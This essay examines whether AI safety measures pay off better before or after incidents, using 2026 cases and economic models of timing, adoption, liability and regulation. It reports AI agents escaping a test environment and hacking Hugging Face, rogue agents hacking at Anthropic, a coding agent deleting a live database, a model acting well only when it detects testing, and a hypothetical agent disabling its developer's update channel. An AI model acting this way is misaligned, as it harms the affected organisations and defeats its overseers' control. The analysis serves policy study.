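# Safety commitments before and after AI incidents: when they are made and what they achieve

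## What counts as acting early or late on AI safety

AI safety commitments are limits that a developer or a lawmaker adopts to reduce the harm AI systems may do. A developer may hold back a release or restrict who can use a model, and a legislature may require companies to test their systems or report failures. A company can act early, by accepting a small delay before anything serious has gone wrong, or late, by stopping training after one of its systems has broken into another company.

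OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported acting both early and late in the summer of 2026. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. It took a much larger step in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped part of its training after its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It is easier to find out which of these courses developers and governments tend to take than whether a large response after an incident achieves what a modest limit beforehand did not.

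### Terms

*Early restraint* means accepting a limit or sacrifice for safety before the harm it is meant to prevent has occurred. OpenAI's pause on internal access is an imperfect example, because the model had already failed in smaller ways. Some earlier warning is probably typical, since hardly anyone gives up something valuable without any sign of trouble. A step still counts as early if it comes before the serious harm.

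*Late escalation* means making a larger safety commitment in response to an incident. The two-week training pause is again a mixed example. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face breach, and preliminary evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety policy classes as critical.

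Here, an *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts on real systems without authorisation. For example, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case in which a coding agent reportedly deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS while working on a task in a separate test copy. Other definitions differ. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "incident" only for events that led to harm, and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts both events that caused harm and events that could have but did not as incidents.

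A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a late catch. In February 2026 a sepsis alert, reportedly generated by AI, prompted staff to start giving intravenous fluid to a dialysis patient for whom it may have been dangerous. A clinician intervened, and Atherton records the case as averted.

A *warning shot* is an incident short of catastrophe that people take as evidence that a much worse one is possible. OpenAI used the term for the Hugging Face breach (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, explained that the label was used because the immediate consequences were limited, but the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more damage. Some writers define the term by the event alone. *Preparing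 for a warning shot*, for example, defines it as a public display of misalignment (an AI system pursuing something its developers did not intend) that does not threaten human survival.

Calling an incident a warning shot still involves a judgement. The essayist Gwern, quoted by a commenter under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", since one person may see a warning where another sees an easily patched bug. Reactions to the breach partly support him. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus stressed that OpenAI had switched off the product's usual guardrails for the test and read the result as an upper bound on what might go wrong, but he still thought it should be a wake-up call. Researchers who count warning shots must therefore establish who drew that conclusion, as well as which breaches occurred.

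### Timing and size

Action on AI safety can be large or small whether it comes early or late. That gives four cases, and something close to an example of each occurred in 2026.

OpenAI's pause on internal access was a small early action, and its pause on Astra was a large one. OpenAI paused Astra's development in August because of what assessments suggested the model could do. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) noted that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach, and said this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over its hacking abilities. The decision came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it was early relative to any harm from Astra but late relative to the harm at Hugging Face. Whether an action counts as early therefore depends on which harm is meant.

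xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, made a late and small response. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in December 2025. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked the editing of photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Late and large responses include OpenAI's training pause and one at its rival Anthropic. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents.

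Most arguments about acting early or late compare a modest precaution before an incident with a dramatic reaction after one, so both timing and size differ. If the dramatic reaction reduces incidents more, the reason may be its size, and the same step might have worked better a year sooner. If the modest precaution does better, a modest reaction afterwards might have done equally well. Isolating the effect of timing requires comparing steps of roughly equal size, such as a two-week pause before a breach and a two-week pause after it, but such pairs are rare.

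### Effort and results

Observers can measure the size of a safety commitment, at least in principle, by how much money a developer spends on safety, how many people work on it, how long it delays a model, what duties the law imposes, and what share of computing power safety work takes. A common form of the last measure is *compute overhead*, the extra computing power a safety measure uses as a percentage of the work it covers. If monitoring adds 5 units of computing to every 100 units of training, the overhead is 5 per cent.

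All of these measure effort, meaning what someone gave up or must now do. Results are a reduction in the number or severity of incidents compared with what would otherwise have happened, and effort can increase greatly without achieving this.

A two-week pause makes a model less dangerous only if the work done during it changes something. OpenAI said it used the two weeks to harden its research environments, deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. The value of the pause depends on whether that work succeeded, not on how long the pause lasted. The length of a delay can also be uncertain, because it is counted from the date the model would otherwise have been released. Axios pointed out that the timing of Astra's release was unclear when OpenAI paused the model.

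Money and staff can be directed at the wrong problems. OpenAI invested in tests before it let its own staff use the long-running model, but those tests did not cover the failures that mattered. A monitoring system has the same compute overhead whether it catches a dangerous action or misses it. A statute creates a legal duty on the day it takes effect, but companies still have to comply and someone has to check that they do.

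The danger also changes as models become more capable, and the same safety budget may buy less protection. A developer can therefore double its safety effort and prevent many incidents, yet still have more of them than the year before. A developer with weak models can have no incidents despite employing almost no safety staff.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Small early steps are not always enough, and it is hard to know which harms they should guard against. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In the central passage, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argues that while people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent,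 control has become costly and slow".

Knowledge is lacking early on because a young technology is still changing shape and, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, its effects become visible only once people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. OpenAI's experience with the long-running model is a small example, since the failures appeared in use. Control is lost through what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other arrangements grow up around the technology and have to be changed along with it. He used "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that has proved mistaken. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure all raise it, a pattern he traced in cases that included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. He argued that competition makes entrenchment worse, because rivals put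 their energy into improving the same design and stop exploring alternatives.

Collingridge argued that because mistakes are unavoidable, decision-makers should prefer options whose errors they can discover quickly and correct easily, and should keep several options open. He did not treat the dilemma as a reason to act early or as an excuse to wait. For AI, his argument suggests that an early limit is most valuable where it keeps a later correction possible. For example, a company can quickly withdraw a model it has shared only with its own staff, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies.

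Critics have found it too simple to divide development into an early stage of ignorance and a late stage of entrenchment. Genus and Stirling report the objection that people learn and adjust throughout development. AI testing partly supports that objection. OpenAI had evidence about Astra's hacking abilities before it released the model, which is the kind of early knowledge that is supposed to be scarce under the dilemma. It is unclear how far such tests can be trusted, however, because OpenAI's earlier tests missed failures.

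### Obstacles to a fair comparison

The evidence for comparing the results of early and late action is skewed in at least three ways, not all of which favour the same side.

Prevented accidents leave no record. If OpenAI's pause on internal access stopped a breach that would have happened in September, no database lists that breach, and only the pause's drawbacks are visible. Other industries partly solve this by recording near misses. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how the US nuclear regulator requires reports of many events that are early steps towards a disaster, even if they came nowhere near causing harm themselves. AI law mostly doesn't require such reports. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), both the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the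 most capable models, require actual harm in most cases before a developer must report. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. International health rules are stricter and require a country to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

Late responses follow the worst cases, which can make them look more or less effective than they are. Imagine a developer whose AI agents take four unauthorised actions in an average month, with the figure varying by chance between one and nine. It tightens its controls after a month with nine. The next month will probably be closer to four whether or not the new controls work, and the company will seem to have succeeded. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Comparisons between companies can instead hide a response's benefits. The developers that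 tighten their controls most are likely to be those with the most dangerous systems, so they may go on having more incidents than their rivals even if the controls helped a great deal. Similarly, patients who take strong drugs die more often than other patients because they were sicker to begin with.

Incident counts also rise when reporting improves. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that its editors and contributors compile largely from news coverage, gained 109 entries between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July, an increase of 36 per cent. Atherton (2026), in the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July, warns against treating clusters in the new entries as measures of how often harm occurred. He searched Kosovo's local press and worked backwards after reports of manipulated media around an election there, and about fifteen of the 148 entries concern that country.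 Others describe much older events, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Several incidents involving AI agents in late July missed the cut-off and will appear in the next batch.

The longer trend has the same weakness. Reported incidents in the database grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had more than all of 2024. Atherton told Booth that the increase partly reflects closer media attention. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, so a simple ranking of companies isn't possible. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* adds that the figures for past years change as new entries are added.

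A second large collection shows how much incident counts depend on method. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held about 17,600 entries in mid-September 2026, about eleven times the number in the AI Incident Database at the end of July. The OECD gathers entries automatically, using language models to sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated items. It changed the sorting method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries, so a sudden change in the count at that date may have nothing to do with AI.

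One remedy is to divide the number of incidents by the volume of AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's data, did this and found that the rate was stable while the number of incidents climbed. This rate is also flawed, because a wave of product announcements would lower it without making anyone safer.

Early and late action are hardest to compare when the safety measure itself adds to the count of incidents and hazards. A company that extends its monitoring after a breach will find incidents it would previously have missed. Precautions can also raise the count. When OpenAI paused Astra, the OECD monitor created an entry for the pause, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026). On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of advanced AI, and the monitor lists their appeal twice as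 a hazard.

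## Models of when it pays to act early

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a developer had acted sooner or later than it did, but a model makes it possible to calculate both outcomes from the same starting point. Models show the conditions under which early restraint does better than late escalation, but they don't establish which of those conditions hold for AI.

### A hazard that doubles

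Suppose exposure to a hazard doubles each period (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32) and each unit of exposure causes one unit of harm. For example, an AI agent might occasionally delete users' files while its user base doubles every six months. Without a safety measure, total harm reaches 31 units after five periods and 63 after six.

If exposure starts at 1 unit and doubles each period, a modest measure that halves harm from the start leaves 15.5 units of harm after five periods. A stronger measure that removes 90 per cent of harm, but only from the fifth period on, leaves 16.6 units, made up of 15 from the four unprotected periods and 1.6 from the fifth. After six periods, the early measure leaves 31.5 units and the late one 19.8. The late measure overtakes so quickly because each period adds more exposure than all the earlier ones together, so a strong measure covers most of the harm even if it starts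 late. If exposure stayed at 1 unit per period, the late measure would not catch up until the ninth.

Timing and strength both differ in that comparison. Separating them gives these totals after six periods:

| | Starts in the first period | Starts in the fifth period |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 50% of harm | 31.5 | 39 |
| Removes 90% of harm | 6.3 | 19.8 |

If both measures are equally strong, the early one always prevents more harm. The late measure does better only because it is stronger. Starting in the fifth period, it must remove about 66 per cent of harm to match an early measure that removes 50 per cent. Waiting therefore makes sense only if an incident makes people willing or able to do much more than they would have done before it. Halving harm from the start and then switching to the 90 per cent measure in the fifth period leaves 12.3 units of harm, less than either measure alone.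 This isn't possible if the early measure prevents the incident that would have persuaded people to adopt the stronger one.

### Incidents that rule out a response

The example assumes that people can still introduce the strong measure in the fifth period, but some incidents could prevent this. For instance, an AI agent might disable the channel through which its developer sends updates, leaving only the safeguards already in place. If that happens in the first four periods, the developer can't introduce the strong measure, and harm reaches 63 units after six periods. The early measure would already be in force and would stay so, which would still keep harm to 31.5 units.

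With a 10 per cent chance of such an incident, waiting leads to 24.1 units of harm on average, which is still better than acting early. With a 30 per cent chance the average is 32.8, which is worse. Acting early becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds about 27 per cent.

The calculation is different for an incident that nobody survives, because what matters is the chance that it happens at all. Suppose each unit of harm carries a 1 per cent chance of such a catastrophe. Over the first four periods, the risk is about 14 per cent for those who wait and 7 per cent for those who halve harm from the start. After six periods, it is 18 per cent for those who waited and 27 per cent for those who acted early. The late measure still leads to a lower total risk, because most of the exposure comes after it takes effect. The possibility of an irreversible catastrophe therefore does not by itself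 justify choosing a modest early measure over a strong late one.

Early action works better if the danger is already present while few people use the system. For example, training a model might cause a catastrophe regardless of how many customers it has. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent in every period without protection, and the early and late measures again reduce it by 50 and 90 per cent respectively. After six periods, the total risk is about 14 per cent with the early measure and 19 per cent with the late one. The late measure doesn't give the lower total risk until the tenth period.

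### Harm that grows by itself

The measures so far reduced the harm from each unit of exposure but did not slow the growth of exposure. Some harms reproduce, such as an infection or a malicious program that copies itself between computers, so stopping a few cases early prevents all the cases that would have followed from them. If the number of cases doubles every T days, a delay of d days multiplies it by 2^(d/T). With a doubling time of 4 days, a week's delay multiplies it by about 3.4 and a two-week delay by about 11. The studies of the 1918 influenza and Covid-19 discussed in a later section test how much timing mattered in epidemics, the best-known case.

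When harm grows exponentially, a weak early measure can keep it lower than a strong late one would for a long time. If a program starts on one computer and the number of infected computers doubles every 4 days, 128 are infected after 28 days. A weak measure that stretches the doubling time to 8 days from the start would keep that number to about 11. If people instead wait until day 28 and then stop the spread completely, 128 computers are still infected, a level that wouldn't be reached until day 56 under the weak measure. To match the weak measure on day 28, they would also have to clean 91 per cent of the infected machines.

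The formula holds only while the doubling time stays the same. Outbreaks slow as targets run out, and the formula then overstates the harm from further delay. The formula also applies only to harm that spreads. An AI system that gives one patient bad medical advice doesn't cause the next piece of bad advice, so the damage from a week's delay depends on how many people use the system that week.

### The irreversibility effect

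Economists have studied waiting for information since 1974. That year, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined choices in which one option is permanent, its value is uncertain, and better information will arrive later. A decision-maker who compares only average costs and benefits will choose the permanent option too often. This is the *irreversibility effect*, and it applies even to people who don't mind risk. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would permanently destroy public forest. A government that kept the forest could still build the road later.

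*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives a two-period example. A project costs 1 and can't be undone. It will turn out to be worth either 2 or 0, with equal probability, and its value becomes known after the first period. Going ahead immediately yields nothing on average, since the expected value of 1 only covers the cost. A decision-maker who waits will go ahead only if the project turns out to be worth 2, which yields a gain of 1 half the time, or 0.5 on average, slightly reduced because it comes later. The advantage of waiting comes entirely from being able to use the information. Economists call this advantage the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

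Going ahead immediately is sometimes better than waiting. If the good outcome is worth 4 instead of 2, going ahead immediately yields 1 on average. Waiting yields a gain of 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, but a period later. Waiting is then better only if the decision-maker values a gain next period at more than two-thirds of the same gain now. A developer that expects competitors to take its customers in the meantime may value it at less than two-thirds.

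Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible step in AI. That irreversibility favours holding the weights back while testing continues, but the delay has value only if it produces information.

The same reasoning can count against early safety measures. If a developer builds an expensive secure data centre and the danger turns out to be minor, it can't recover the money. If the safety spending is harder to reverse than the harm, the irreversibility effect favours waiting. Restraint that is easy to lift, such as a temporary limit on access, avoids this problem.

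### When expected information is no reason for caution

In the simplest versions of the argument, today's decision affects the future only by removing options. But many harms also build up. Greenhouse gases emitted today add to later warming, even if nobody ever wants to undo the emissions completely. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) showed in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that when harms build up, the prospect of better information can justify less caution today.

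In their model, people consume a possibly toxic substance in two periods, and the damage in the second depends on how much they have consumed in total. Between the two periods, scientists report on how toxic the substance is. The question is whether a society that expects a more informative report should consume less at the start.

A better report from the scientists has two opposing effects. Society will be able to adjust its later consumption to the facts, which makes it better off on average and gives it less reason to cut consumption now. But society will also react more strongly to whatever the scientists find, which makes its future less predictable. Careful people prepare for an unpredictable future by making sacrifices early.

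Which effect is stronger depends on two features of people's preferences. *Risk aversion* is how much they dislike uncertain outcomes, and *prudence* is how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save. If v(x) is the satisfaction people get from an amount x, then risk aversion is −v″/v′ and prudence is −v‴/v″. Expecting to learn more justifies more caution only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

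The condition that prudence be more than twice risk aversion is stricter than it may look. In a form of preferences that economists often use, prudence is (γ + 1)/γ times risk aversion, where γ is a constant, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and explaining why shares have earned so much more than safe assets would require a value of about 30. With γ that high, better information would justify more exposure today in this model.

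In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, Gollier and colleagues found that a more informative report cut initial consumption from 10 to 4. They represented irreversibility by not letting later consumption fall below zero, and with that constraint initial consumption fell to less than 2. With γ at 2, better information raised initial consumption. Adding irreversibility then made the overall effect ambiguous, because it tended to lower initial consumption while the other effects tended to raise it.

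*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the original result holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

These results concern only the extra restraint that someone should accept *because more information is coming*, and they show that such restraint is not always justified when research will soon reduce uncertainty. A developer may still have good reason to limit a dangerous product today, even if it expects to learn nothing more, so the results do not imply that early restraint is usually a mistake.

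### Gradual adoption of AI

The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time, and some sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, since improvements in a system's writing, for example, also make its disinformation more effective.

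The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely one is ever to happen. A planner who cares about the whole of society should therefore let the least dangerous sectors adopt first and add others as confidence grows. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up later.

How slowly to adopt the technology depends on the model's assumptions. In the main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology can't go back to the old one, and the damage is one to five times what a sector produces. Under these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster reduce the 20 per cent chance to about 8 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent.

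If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because it makes a disaster worse and puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a delay now gives up a smaller share of them. This holds only if the damage would exceed the benefits; in sectors where the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Adoption is slow partly because the model assumes that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. In the slower-growth case, the model's rule keeps every sector on the old technology for about 18 years. AI that is already much more useful than what it replaces would justify earlier adoption.

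Private companies would adopt faster than the planner, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt in the wrong order, for example if a social media platform profits from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A tax matched to each sector's danger would correct both problems, but regulators would need to know a great deal to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a simpler rule that lets low-risk sectors choose freely and legally bars high-risk ones from adopting the technology until it has a longer safe record.

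### Learning from use

The Toronto economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objected that slow adoption may slow learning. In the MIT model, society learns at the same rate whether every sector uses AI or none does, which Gans calls "lab learning". He built a model with "learning by doing", in which people discover harms only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

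Suppose full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period but causes damage of 4 if the technology is harmful. A planner thinks there is a 28 per cent chance that it is, and values results in the next period at 90 per cent of results now. Adoption loses 0.12 on average in the first period (1 minus 0.28 × 4), so a planner who could learn nothing from it would refuse. But if use reveals whether the technology is harmful and adoption can be reversed, the planner will continue only if it is safe. The option to continue adds about 0.65 (0.9 × 0.72), which raises the overall value to 0.53 and makes full adoption worthwhile.

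Irreversible adoption removes most of that advantage. With the same numbers, the planner should let only about 42 per cent of the economy adopt in the first period, and the expected gain falls to 0.03. Learning by doing still raises this planner's adoption, which would otherwise be zero. It lowers adoption by an optimistic planner, who would otherwise adopt in every sector but now holds some back until the evidence is available.

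The disagreement is about whether people can discover AI's harms without widespread use. Acemoglu and Lensman made their assumption for simplicity but thought it reasonable, since people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is everywhere. They also accept that early adoption might help society learn. Gans agrees that laboratory testing works for products such as medicines, which behave much the same in use as in testing, but doubts that it works where people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, students may lose motivation when AI makes cheating easy, but they may also gain a personal tutor, and a short trial would not show which effect is larger in the long term. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess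 in advance.

Each side is probably right about different harms. Testers can ask a model to break into a computer system before its release, which is how OpenAI obtained its early evidence about Astra, but they can't easily test how ten years of AI tutoring affects a generation of pupils. Between testing and public release, a developer can have its own staff use the model, as OpenAI did with its model for long tasks. This let the company learn from real use while few people were exposed.

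### The case for iterative deployment

*Iterative deployment* means releasing systems in steps and learning from how people use each one. Its advocates argue that real use reveals problems no laboratory would find, and that it is better to find them while the systems are still weak and few people depend on them. Gans made a version of this case in Business & Finance in 2024. He accepted that a pause might be advisable, but he wanted fears about AI to rest on more than speculation and favoured small-scale experiments while people could still limit the damage. He also argued that regulators have a stronger reason to act on harms seen in practice, because those harms are clearly real. People also get the benefits of the technology sooner.

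Learning about a system's dangers from its early use works only if harm appears quickly. In Gans's model, full adoption reveals any danger by the next period. If the number of users doubles every six months and it takes 18 months to notice a problem and respond, eight times as many people are exposed by the time anyone acts. Releasing a system in steps helps only if the developer keeps each step small until the evidence from the previous one has arrived.

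Iterative deployment also requires someone who is able and willing to withdraw a release, which rules out publishing a model's weights. The planner in Gans's model stops as soon as harm appears, but a company that bears only part of the damage has reason to continue even when it could withdraw. Iterative deployment is therefore a weaker safeguard when a private developer carries it out than when the planner does, unless a regulator can step in.

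Lessons from one release must also apply to the next. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that favours stricter rules, gives reasons to doubt that they will. It notes that outsiders can change a model after its release and that removing its safety training may cost as little as 200 dollars. A system that keeps learning in use may gradually diverge from the version its developer tested. A more capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then, which would make laboratory tests less informative and could make a good record in small trials misleading too.

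Like Gans, CFG observes that tests before release miss dangers that appear only in use, but it draws the opposite conclusion. It proposes that governments decide which systems are too dangerous to develop at all and require safety guarantees before development begins. Much of the disagreement is about how bad the first serious failure would be. Learning from use works only if society can recover from the failure and use what it learned to respond better next time. The same developer could therefore reasonably use iterative deployment for a system that might give poor tax advice and refuse it for one that might help someone build a biological weapon.

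Preparation before an incident can make a late response more effective. Gans suggests investing early in computer security, tools against misinformation, and regulators who can act quickly. Like Collingridge, he would keep several options open, in his case by funding rival AI designs even if one dominates the market. He cites nuclear power as a warning, because military priorities shaped the choice of reactor designs. In the doubling example, the 90 per cent measure is already available in the fifth period. In practice someone has to develop it first, and if they start only when the incident begins, it will arrive later.

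## Models of why safety effort waits, and the dispute over warning shots

A planner who cares about everyone would often act before an incident. Private developers have weaker reasons to act early, and an incident can suddenly change those reasons. Some people who worry about AI therefore place their hopes in a warning shot, while others think relying on one is dangerous.

### Who pays for a delay

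Suppose testing a model for another month would prevent an expected $30 million of harm but cost the developer $10 million in lost profit. If the developer had to pay for all of the harm, it would delay the release. But if it expects to bear only a fifth, or $6 million, through fines, lawsuits and lost customers, while the rest falls on other people, it will release the model on time, because delaying would cost it $4 million more than it would save.

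Competition widens the gap between the company's interests and society's. If 7 million of the lost profit would go to rivals, society as a whole loses only 3 million from the delay. The company still loses the full 10 million, so it turns down a delay that would leave society 27 million better off.

An incident can reverse the company's decision even if the model is no more dangerous than before. If customers and regulators start watching closely, the company may expect to bear half of the harm instead of a fifth. The month of testing would then save it 15 million and still cost 10 million.

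*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, describes two kinds of developer that give up only limited usefulness for safety. One cares about the risks but is in a hurry, for example because it thinks it would be disastrous if a competitor a year behind caught up. The other cares much less and gives up only what others can force it to. If well-informed employees apply the pressure, perhaps by threatening to quit, they can ask for the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness given up. If the pressure comes from the public or a regulator with different beliefs, the company has reason to choose whatever satisfies them.

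Pressure after a widely reported incident comes largely from outsiders. Developers who wait until then to increase their safety effort may therefore choose measures that are easy to see and explain, such as a pause of a stated length, over less visible work that would prevent more harm.

### Safety in a market without rules

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much companies would invest in safety if they cared only about profit. In its setup, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money through penalties or a damaged reputation, but the provider loses nothing directly.

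The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then negotiates an access fee, decides how much extra safety training to pay for, and finally chooses how much to sell. At every step, the companies anticipate what will happen later.

In equilibrium, when no company can gain by changing only its own decision, each agency has a target level of safety and adds enough to bring the model up to that level. If the target is 100 units and the provider's training contributes 60, the agency adds 40. If the provider raises its contribution to 80, the agency adds only 20 and the total stays at 100. Total safety rises only if the provider contributes more than 100, in which case the agencies add nothing.

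The provider benefits from safety only through higher access fees, and it has to share that benefit with the agencies, so it may invest less than would maximise the industry's combined profits. If it charges by subscription and the agencies are still topping up, it collects s^(1/(1−ρ)) times the best amount of safety data for the industry. Here s is the provider's share of the gains, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well its data transfers to the agencies' work. If both are 0.5, it collects a quarter of that amount. The agencies would jointly be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone.

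Competition between the agencies, by contrast, leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it win customers from its rivals. In the earlier example, safety work helped rivals because it delayed a release, whereas in Tsoy's model it requires money but no extra time. Fiercer competition can still reduce total safety in the model by shrinking the profits that make investment worthwhile.

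Tsoy then adds regulation and assumes perfect enforcement. Auditors who hold the provider to a minimum standard never reduce total safety, but they may not increase it. In the example, forcing the provider from 60 units to 80 leaves total safety unchanged because the agencies add less. A minimum for the finished chatbots helps only if it exceeds the agencies' own target. Larger fines for accidents raise that target. All of these measures can reduce profits, and a very strict standard might drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid that problem but cost public money. They should go to the agencies as long as the agencies are still topping up the provider's safety work, and to the provider after that.

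Making the provider liable for accidents does not always increase safety. If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider recovers the cost through higher fees and safety stays the same. Additional liability increases safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it may reduce safety by making the whole business less profitable.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and covers only errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. It also assumes that access to AI doesn't let one agency drive the others out of business. It therefore applies better to faulty customer service than to a race between the companies that train the most capable models.

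### How a weak rule can lower safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that a weak safety rule can leave a product less safe than no rule. In their model, one company creates a general-purpose AI system and a second, specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to divide the revenue. Next, the creator sets the system's initial level of safety, which the specialist can then raise.

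In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they divide the revenue equally, their formulas give these results:

| Rule | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
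| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Creator must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Creator must reach 0.50 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 for the specialist lets the creator stop investing, even though the product would reach 0.50 without the minimum. The specialist must then supply all of the safety, and it does so because it still makes a tiny profit. The creator still receives almost as much revenue as before.

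The weaker rule in the table reduces safety more, since safety falls to the minimum. A minimum of 0.38 reduces safety by about a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the creator earns more by investing as before, so the rule has no effect. A minimum above 0.50 increases safety.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for the specialist backfires under any division of revenue that gives both companies a share. If the companies negotiate the division after learning of the rule, then with the 0.49 minimum the creator takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit, but final safety is still 0.49.

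Strong rules for both companies make the product safer and increase both companies' profits. The companies could in theory agree to the same thing voluntarily, but the specialist would have reason to break the agreement. Once the creator had invested 0.50, the specialist could add just 0.25 and make a profit of 0.313 instead of 0.250. The creator would be left with 0.125, less than it earns without any agreement, so it would never invest the 0.50. A binding rule removes this problem, which may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

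Early rules are often modest, and lawmakers may set them close to what companies already do, where the model predicts they can backfire. Lawmakers can avoid this by including the creator or by setting a minimum clearly above current practice. A rule for the creator alone can't backfire in this example, because the specialist always adds 0.25 to whatever it receives. So the warning applies more to rules about particular uses of AI than to laws that bind the creators, such as California's SB 53.

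Tsoy did not find this effect and points to the earlier model's simpler cost formula and lack of competition between specialists as reasons. The timing of negotiations also matters. In the backfiring model, the companies fix their shares before the creator invests, so a creator that neglects safety still receives its full share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate fees after the investment, and a provider that neglects safety has to accept lower fees. Backfiring is therefore more likely under a long-term revenue-sharing deal than where customers can inspect a finished model before agreeing a price.

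### The thermostat model

In both market models, beliefs about danger are fixed, although in reality incidents change those beliefs. In the *thermostat model*, from September 2026, beliefs and safety effort affect each other. Visible warning signs make companies, governments and the public more worried, which leads to more safety effort. That effort reduces the number of warning signs, and people relax. Effort settles at the level where people feel safe enough to stop adding to it.

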